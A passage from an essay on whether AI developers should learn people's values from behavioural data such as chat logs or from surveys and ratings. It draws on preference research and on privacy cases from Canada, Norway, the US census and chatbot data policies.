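The company in this model tries to make its users happy but fails because it treats behaviour as preference. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues don't claim that all engagement is bad, and they suggest that even a little information of another kind could help a platform distinguish chips from salad. The model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real products resemble the chips. A long session with a chatbot is at least as ambiguous, since people may keep writing either because the answers help or because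 none of them do.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested the difference on Twitter, which ranked posts by predicting what each user would reply to, share or linger on. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

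Across all topics, people wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the latest ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18 standard deviations). The political tweets it chose expressed much more anger, and the algorithm's selection left people feeling worse about the other political side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm.

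Behaviour was a passable guide to what people wanted in general but a poor one on politics, where values matter most. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and the study captured only single moments, so the exact effect sizes may not generalise.

Ranking tweets by what people said they wanted reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. People may sincerely prefer to hear only from those who agree with them, and a developer who asks about their values will have to decide how to handle that preference.

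### Ratings of the same answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the ratings used in RLHF often don't reflect genuine preferences either, even though a rating, unlike time spent, at least records the person's judgement of the answer. In the PRISM data, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, each pair rated by the same person. In 20% of the pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

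Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

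That last result is the most troubling for anyone who hopes to fix bad labels by collecting more. Random mistakes cancel out in a large dataset, but the less consistent raters were also more lenient, by about 13 points, and adding more raters like them would reproduce that leniency. This doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether removing the others produces a better model.

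Most ratings seem meaningful, especially when one answer is clearly better. The paper's conclusion that people had no real preference in 25 of 44 cases is weaker evidence than it first appears, because those 44 were selected for their clashing scores. When PluriHarms raters saw two versions of the same request, 71% of their scores were within 15 points of each other.

### Answers made up on the spot

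Defenders of behavioural data can use much of this against surveys, because the research behind Ghafouri and colleagues' argument began with surveys. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. People often reply to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and results change greatly when "don't know" is an option. People also judge the same treatment differently when it is described as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate.

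People also flatter themselves in surveys, which is why Warner invented randomized response. Survey questions are remote from the situations they describe, so a healthy person who tells a pollster that a chatbot should never discuss assisted dying may feel differently after being diagnosed with a serious illness. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes PRISM's open-ended answers as "top of mind" and probably shaped by whatever respondents had recently seen in the media.

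People who ask about their own problems also know things that a hired rater doesn't. Yeh and colleagues note that two answers to a request for travel advice may take completely different approaches, and a rater who knows nothing about the traveller can't tell which is better. The nurse knows whether an answer about her insurance addressed her own contract.

These objections don't make behaviour the better measure of values. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest tests that apply to any kind of evidence: a real preference should last over time, stay the same when the wording changes, fit the person's other attitudes and predict what they do. A surveyor can run the first two tests by asking the same people again or rewording the question, but a company with chat logs has to wait until a user happens to face the same choice twice.

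### Stated priorities and the answers people reward

PRISM's participants said what mattered to them and then rated answers, but their ratings only weakly matched their stated priorities. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked into why, using 29,347 ratings from 1,396 of the participants. They first measured qualities such as factuality and creativity by computer, from the text of each answer. By this measure, people who said they cared most about a quality didn't reward it more. Chen and colleagues then used other participants' opinions of the models instead, and found that people who cared about a quality did favour models that others thought strong in it.

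Part of the apparent gap between words and behaviour therefore came from how researchers measured the behaviour. People seem to know roughly which qualities they value, but unless someone asks, they don't report how much they respond to length, formatting and refusals. These features were at least as closely linked to their ratings as the computer's measures of the survey qualities were. Participants whose feedback asked for shorter answers did give length less weight, so a more concrete question would have captured some of this.

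Knowing more about each person hardly improved predictions of their choices. The best use of personal information improved them by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone together improved them by 1.11. Participants had a median of only six conversations, so this doesn't show what a company could learn from years of someone's chats. The result suggests that a developer should improve its general model before it builds files on individuals.

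The best recent evidence in favour of choices comes from *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026). In the study, 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with real money at stake, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of a person's next 13 choices from their past choices, and 71% from their written instructions. Two past choices were as useful as the instructions. Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choices, so most of the difference arose because people are bad at writing instructions.

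The experiment measured success by later choices, which favours earlier choices as evidence. An accurate prediction of someone's gambling would count as a success even if they regretted how they gamble. Using choices helped most for people who departed most often from the standard theory of rational choice, and they might not want an agent to copy those departures. Lotteries also differ greatly from religion or assisted dying. But the result is useful for a debate about surveillance, because the choices that predicted later ones so well came from paid volunteers who made them in under half an hour.

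### Which uses need behavioural data

A survey of one or two thousand carefully recruited people will usually give a more accurate estimate of what a country thinks than chat logs, and it can include the half of adults who don't use chatbots. Surveys are also better suited to questions of principle, such as whether a chatbot should try to change someone's mind about religion, because behaviour rarely reveals what a person would endorse on reflection.

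People can't fully describe what makes one answer more useful to them than another, so learning this requires watching them choose, but it can be done with their knowledge. Volunteers can rate answers to their own questions, as they did for PRISM, or donate some of their chats and report a week later whether the advice worked. A few thousand of these reports would also help a company interpret the long sessions and abandoned chats it already sees.

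The case for logs is stronger when a company wants to know how its own product performs for its users. The logs cover all of those users, and only real use shows how often the system crashes, refuses harmless requests or gives advice that people come back to complain about. To answer most of these questions, the company needs counts rather than anyone's views, and it can get those counts with private methods such as those Google used on Gemini chats.

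A large volume of data is hard to replace for only one task here, which is finding situations that nobody thought to ask about. If one chat in 100,000 concerns health insurance during a strike, a million chats will contain about ten, while a thousand donated chats will probably contain none. Biased coverage also does less harm in this task, because the company only has to notice that the problem exists. It can then ask a representative sample an invented version of the question.

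## What consent, law and public trust allow

A company can search its chat logs for problems nobody thought to ask about, publish the results with a very low epsilon, and still hold every chat. Differential privacy limits what readers can learn from the results, but it doesn't settle whether the company should have the chats, how long it may keep them or what else it may do with them. Statistical agencies have faced these questions with bank and shop records, which private companies also collect for their own purposes.

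### Bank transactions in Canada

In October 2018, a news outlet reported that Statistics Canada, the national statistical agency, planned to obtain the bank transactions of 500,000 households without their consent. The agency wanted the value, date and payee of every payment, the balance after it, and the account holder's name, date of birth and social insurance number. It planned to link this to census data and to choose a different 500,000 households each year. It had tested the idea on employees who volunteered, then written to nine banks.

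The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated after 103 complaints about Statistics Canada's plan to collect bank data and about credit records the agency had already obtained on about 24 million people (*Statistics Canada*, 2019). The Commissioner found the credit project lawful but had serious doubts about the bank plan. The Statistics Act gives the agency access to records that an organisation already maintains, but the banks would have had to compile new ones from separate databases. The Commissioner made no formal finding on the bank plan because Statistics Canada halted it before collecting any data.

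The investigation also applied a test of necessity and proportionality, which Canadian privacy law did not require the agency to pass. It has four questions:

1. Is the collection necessary for a specific and important public goal?
2. Is it likely to achieve that goal?
3. Is the loss of privacy in proportion to the goal?
4. Could a less intrusive method achieve the same thing?

Statistics Canada wanted better figures on household spending, partly to support policies against poverty. The Commissioner accepted that this goal could be important enough, and that falling response rates were making surveys less effective. But the agency had never said how accurate the figures needed to be, so nobody could judge whether it needed a record of every purchase.

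On the third question, Statistics Canada argued that it would publish only totals and keep the records confidential. AI companies make a similar argument about chat logs. The Commissioner replied that these safeguards matter but aren't enough, because if they were, the agency could collect almost anything. A full list of someone's payments reveals lawful choices they may not want the government to know about, and the Commissioner compared collecting such lists to "total state surveillance". The agency also pointed out that it would take data from less than 3% of households. The Commissioner answered that new samples every year would eventually cover nearly everyone, though at that rate it would take more than 30 years.

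The agency had considered a larger survey and anonymised bank data and concluded that neither would fill the gaps, but the Commissioner wasn't persuaded. Britain and New Zealand used only aggregate financial data from companies. Other options included paid panels, extra sampling of small groups, and running the analysis on a bank's own computers. The investigation did not test whether these alternatives would have worked as well, so its answer to the fourth question is weaker than its answer to the third.

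Statistics Canada then cut the plan to 5,000 households for a trial and 130,000 for the final phase, with 16 pieces of information per record instead of 32. In a follow-up report, *Compliance Monitoring of Statistics Canada's Financial Transactions Project* (2021), the Commissioner welcomed the cuts but still found the project's goals too vague to weigh against the loss of privacy. One stated benefit was that understanding household spending makes decisions easier for businesses. If a developer collected chats "to align AI with human values", that goal would be too vague in the same way.

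### Grocery receipts in Norway

Statistics Norway (SSB) got further. In 2022 it ordered the country's four largest grocery chains to hand over their receipts, and the payment company Nets to hand over debit card transactions. By matching the time, shop and amount, SSB could work out which household had bought what. It expected to link more than 70% of grocery purchases to a payment, according to the news site Life in Norway.

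Statistics Norway (SSB) had good statistical reasons for collecting transaction data. Its spending survey asks people to keep a diary of their purchases, and groceries make up about 70% of the items they record. SSB also believed it had a clear mandate, since the government's notes on the 2019 statistics law had named card payments and supermarket data as possible sources. Egge-Hoveid's *A new approach*, written from inside the agency, reports that millions of transactions arrived within six months, the press and the companies objected, and the data protection authority banned the collection in April 2023. SSB deleted the data and did not appeal. Egge-Hoveid concludes that legal authority is necessary but "not necessarily sufficient".

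The authority, Datatilsynet, restated its reasons in its *Høringsuttalelse* (2026), a response to a new proposal. The original plan had intruded too far on privacy, and SSB had based it on an order of its own, which was not a clear and predictable enough legal basis. The new plan, in SSB's *Høring av forslag til forskrift om opplysningsplikt for transaksjonsdata* (2026), would rest on a regulation that the public could comment on first. It works as follows:

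1. The banks send SSB all debit card payments after a delay.
2. SSB draws a random sample of at most 10% of them. It also picks out the payments of people who have agreed to take part in its spending survey, and deletes the rest.
3. Only then do the grocery chains send their receipts. SSB takes anonymous sales figures from all of them and draws another sample of at most 10%.
4. Software matches the two samples while keeping account numbers apart from shopping lists. Staff who produce the statistics see only grouped results.

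SSB can link a purchase only if both the payment and the receipt fall into the samples. With two independent samples of 10%, the chance of this is $0.1\times0.1$, or 1%. That would give about 2.5 million linked receipts a year, roughly one per household. A single receipt reveals far less about a family than a year of shopping, but together the receipts describe shopping across the whole country. An AI company could similarly study at most one chat per account.

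Datatilsynet thinks that the new plan probably has a legal basis and that SSB has done what it can to reduce the data. It still questions whether the state should collect such records at all. SSB would receive records of every payment before deleting most of them, and it concedes that payees can reveal a person's religion, politics, health or union membership. Datatilsynet notes that nearly 40% of Norwegian households have only one member, so household data often describe a single person.

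Norway's consumer council, Forbrukerrådet (2026), supports the aim because existing statistics can miss vulnerable households, but only if privacy is secure now and in the future.

### The US census in wartime

Nobody can guarantee that records will stay secure, because a later government can change the law that protects them. Before the 1910 US census, President Taft proclaimed that it had nothing to do with army service or law enforcement, and that nobody could be harmed by answering. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, describe how officials later used people's answers to prosecute men who failed to register for the draft in the First World War. The officials argued that the proclamation lacked the force of law, and the census statute's ban on disclosure covered only businesses.

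By the Second World War the law protected individuals too, but in March 1942 Congress set that protection aside. Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act allowed the Commerce Secretary to share individual records for use in the war. The Census Bureau had helped lobby for the act, according to Anderson and Seltzer's research as reported by the Los Angeles Times (2007).

The US Census Bureau gave officials block-by-block figures on where Japanese Americans lived, to help round them up for internment. The figures named no one, but Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the Bureau, told LAist that they showed which blocks to go to.

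In August 1943 the Bureau also gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area, seven days after the request. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that the official reason was a threat to President Roosevelt, made by a man who had since been hospitalised for schizophrenia. Anderson and Seltzer found no record of similar lists for other areas, and could not tell whether anyone on the list had been under surveillance. Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, notes that the disclosure was legal.

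For decades, the accepted view was that no such release had happened. *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, an archived document, acknowledges that the act suspended confidentiality but reports no evidence that identifiable information was ever released. Anderson and Seltzer found the memos in the Commerce Department's files, because the Bureau had kept no record of them. People who answer a census therefore can't count on finding out later if someone breaks a promise to them.

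The noise in the 2020 tables would have done little to prevent this. An error of three people can't hide a block where 100 Japanese Americans live, and under central privacy the data holder still has the true names. Local noise would have protected individuals better, because a government that seized the randomly flipped answers would find a small group's members hidden among many false reports. But a neighbourhood where most people belonged to the group would still stand out.

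Congress restored the confidentiality of census records in 1947, and the law is stricter today, but Congress can still change it. Hardy (2026), in *Counted*, reports that the White House budget office is reviewing plans to ask about citizenship in the 2030 census and to reclassify noncitizens as nonresidents. Both plans could make immigrants more wary of giving answers, even though neither would release anyone's answers.

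### Fear of disclosure and response

In 2019 the Census Bureau tested a citizenship question by sending forms to about 480,000 households, half of which got a version with the question. The question did not significantly change the overall response rate, but it slightly lowered response in some areas with many noncitizens or Hispanic residents. This pattern would be expected if fear mainly deters the people with most to lose from disclosure, though the experiment did not measure fear directly. A developer that looked only at its average response rate could miss a similar drop within particular groups.

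Eleanor Singer and two colleagues reviewed experiments on promises of confidentiality in 1995 and found that the promises raised response when the questions were sensitive, but otherwise made little difference.

Explaining differential privacy can also make people more willing to share data, depending on the explanation. Rachel Cummings, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Elissa Redmiles surveyed 2,424 people for a 2021 study and found that people were more willing to share data when they thought leaks were less likely. But short descriptions of differential privacy like those companies and the media use did not make them more willing. In a 2023 study of 963 people, Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues described the protection as odds instead. People were more willing to share data than when given a standard description that left out epsilon, and they became less willing as the protection weakened.

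Both studies asked about hypothetical situations, so they don't show how many more people would answer a real survey. But they suggest that people can understand a privacy guarantee well enough to refuse a weak one. An honest account of the 2020 census's epsilon of 19.61 might have discouraged some people from responding.

### What chatbot users agree to

Most chatbot users are never clearly asked for consent of this kind. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2025. All six appeared to train on consumer chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. ChatGPT users could refuse by switching off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone".

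Anthropic had been an exception until it changed its consumer terms in August 2025. It asked users to choose whether to allow training, with the switch already set to allow it. It would keep chats from users who allowed training for up to five years. For other users, it would keep chats they had deleted for about 30 days. Business customers generally have separate contracts that exclude training.

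Leaving a default setting on is weak evidence of consent, because the person may approve, may not care or may never have seen it. But opt-out terms at least let people refuse, unlike the Canadian and Norwegian plans.

Anthropic's terms for research interviews are more specific. For sessions since 23 March 2026, the company may combine a person's answers with "aggregated, privacy-preserving summaries" of how that person uses Claude, and may compare their answers across interviews. Employees who need the interview data can see it, and the company may share it with selected researchers or journalists, subject to choices the person makes during the session.

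Linking interviews to behavioural data could help researchers study why people's stated values differ from what they do, but it also makes refusal harder to manage. A nurse might be happy to discuss AI for 15 minutes but not to have a summary of her questions about lithium attached to her answers. Asking for separate consent to the link would let her do the interview and refuse the link.

### Courts and deleted chats

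A company may also be unable to keep its promise to delete users' chats. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. The order came in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September.

The court then ordered OpenAI to give the other side's lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The lawyers had to keep the chats confidential. But the users had no part in the dispute, and removing names from free text protects their privacy poorly.

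A court can demand only data that still exists, so if a company trains a model with differential privacy and deletes the chats, the court can learn very little about any one user from the model. The noise added in training makes no difference if the company keeps the chats for five years in case they become useful, because the court can demand the chats themselves.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires every organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data. SSB relies on its public duties when it uses the records of people it hasn't asked, and on consent for its survey participants. An AI company has no public duty to collect chats, so it usually relies on consent or on "legitimate interest", which requires it to weigh its purpose against people's rights.

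In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, accepted that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model. The company must have a lawful and clearly stated purpose, need the data for it, and show that people's rights don't outweigh its interest. This test is close to the Canadian one, but it is binding. The Board added that a model trained on personal data does not automatically count as anonymous. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to recognise legitimate interest as a basis for AI development and to give people an unconditional right to object.

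The rules are stricter for data about health, religion, political opinions and union membership. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific exception to use such data. The nurse's record contains her illness, religion and union membership. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the stricter rules also cover data that reveal such facts indirectly, so those rules could apply to a preference label that hints at someone's politics. In Europe, a survey with explicit consent therefore has a much firmer legal basis than a large store of chats.

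### The limits of consent

Even explicit consent can't cover what people don't foresee. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues examined 100,342 ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini conversations that users had shared through public links, and found private information that posed a risk in 8% of them. In longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation.

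Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people may become less careful as a conversation goes on. People might instead give details once a general answer has failed to help. The sample is unusual, since most people never share their chats. The automated detector matched experts' judgments only 77.5% of the time and had no separate categories for religion or political opinions. Whatever the reason for the pattern, someone who agrees to share a chat at the start doesn't yet know what it will contain. A developer could ask at the end instead, and show the person the text before they decide.

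People who reread their own transcript can remove a name, but few would guess that a language model could infer who they are from a description of their research, as one did with scientists Anthropic interviewed.

The other objection is that refusals skew the sample. Suppose 30% of a population strongly object to surveillance. If 10% of them and 50% of everyone else agree to take part, objectors will make up only about 8% of the sample, and the developer would greatly underestimate how common their view is.

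SSB uses this argument to justify collecting people's payment records without asking them, since bank records don't depend on who agrees to keep a diary. The argument is strong for spending, which the records measure directly, but much weaker for values, because chat logs have their own gaps and don't measure values directly. A better remedy is to ask the people who decline to take part one anonymous question, such as whether they object to surveillance, and use the answers to estimate how far the sample is skewed. Some people will refuse that too, and a developer has to let them and accept some error.

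### Testing a plan to collect preferences

Suppose a developer plans to keep all the chats of its 2.5 million users in one country for five years. It will add each user's age, religion and postcode, and train a reward model that is meant to represent the whole population. It promises to train with a person-level epsilon of 1. The four Canadian questions would apply as follows:

1. **Necessity.** "Learning human values" is too vague. A specific version would be to find out what each of 20 groups wants on 100 issues, to within five percentage points. That could be important, since a model that ignores minorities may serve them badly.
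2. **Effectiveness.** The plan does badly here, because 2.5 million self-selected users may tell the developer no more about the country than 400 people chosen at random.
3. **Proportionality.** Five years of chats can reveal as much as bank records do, and often the reasons as well. The epsilon doesn't stop the developer, a thief or a court from reading them.
4. **Alternatives.** A paid survey of about 51,000 people would meet the same goal, so the plan clearly fails this question.

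A narrower plan could pass, such as one meant only to discover problems that the developer's survey writers had missed. The developer could sample one chat in a hundred from users who haven't refused, take at most one per account, produce summaries with differential privacy, and delete its working copies within 30 days. The goal is specific, and donated chats would probably miss the rarest cases. These safeguards would limit the added privacy risk, but the existing risk from storing the original chats would remain, because those chats would stay in users' accounts for as long as the users wanted them.

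A company's data collection is easier to justify than a government's, because its users are free to leave, while a government can compel people to hand over data. A company could therefore object that this test was designed for governments. But its users can't vote on its terms, while Norwegians could at least comment on SSB's regulation before it took effect.

### Independent trustees

An independent trustee could give users some of that control. A survey firm would keep the participants' names, the trustee would hold their answers, and the developer would receive only totals or a model trained with noise. The trustee would review each new use, refuse any that participants had not agreed to, and publish the epsilon for each use it approved. The developer could then no longer use the data in new ways just by rewriting its terms.

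The history of official statistics offers some evidence that independent custodians of data resist pressure to disclose it. Anderson and Seltzer describe an early census director who refused his department secretary's order to open manufacturers' returns to investigators. The cabinet decided that the government should not use the returns that way. In the 1920s, when a congressional committee threatened to subpoena carmakers' records from Ethelbert Stewart, the Commissioner of Labor Statistics, he reportedly replied that he would burn them first.

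But the Census Bureau also had officials committed to confidentiality in 1942, and it still handed over names once the law allowed it. A trustee would have to obey a valid court order or a new statute, just as a company does. If it served several developers, it would also hold a larger collection of sensitive data, and Canada's banks warned that such collections attract hackers.

The trustee's agreement with participants therefore needs to include a fixed date for deletion. The trustee could destroy the link to people's names once the survey firm has paid them, and the individual answers once the developer has trained and audited its model. Deleting the answers would prevent anyone from seizing them, but if someone later complained that the model treats Quakers unfairly, the developer would have to ask Quakers again to check the complaint.
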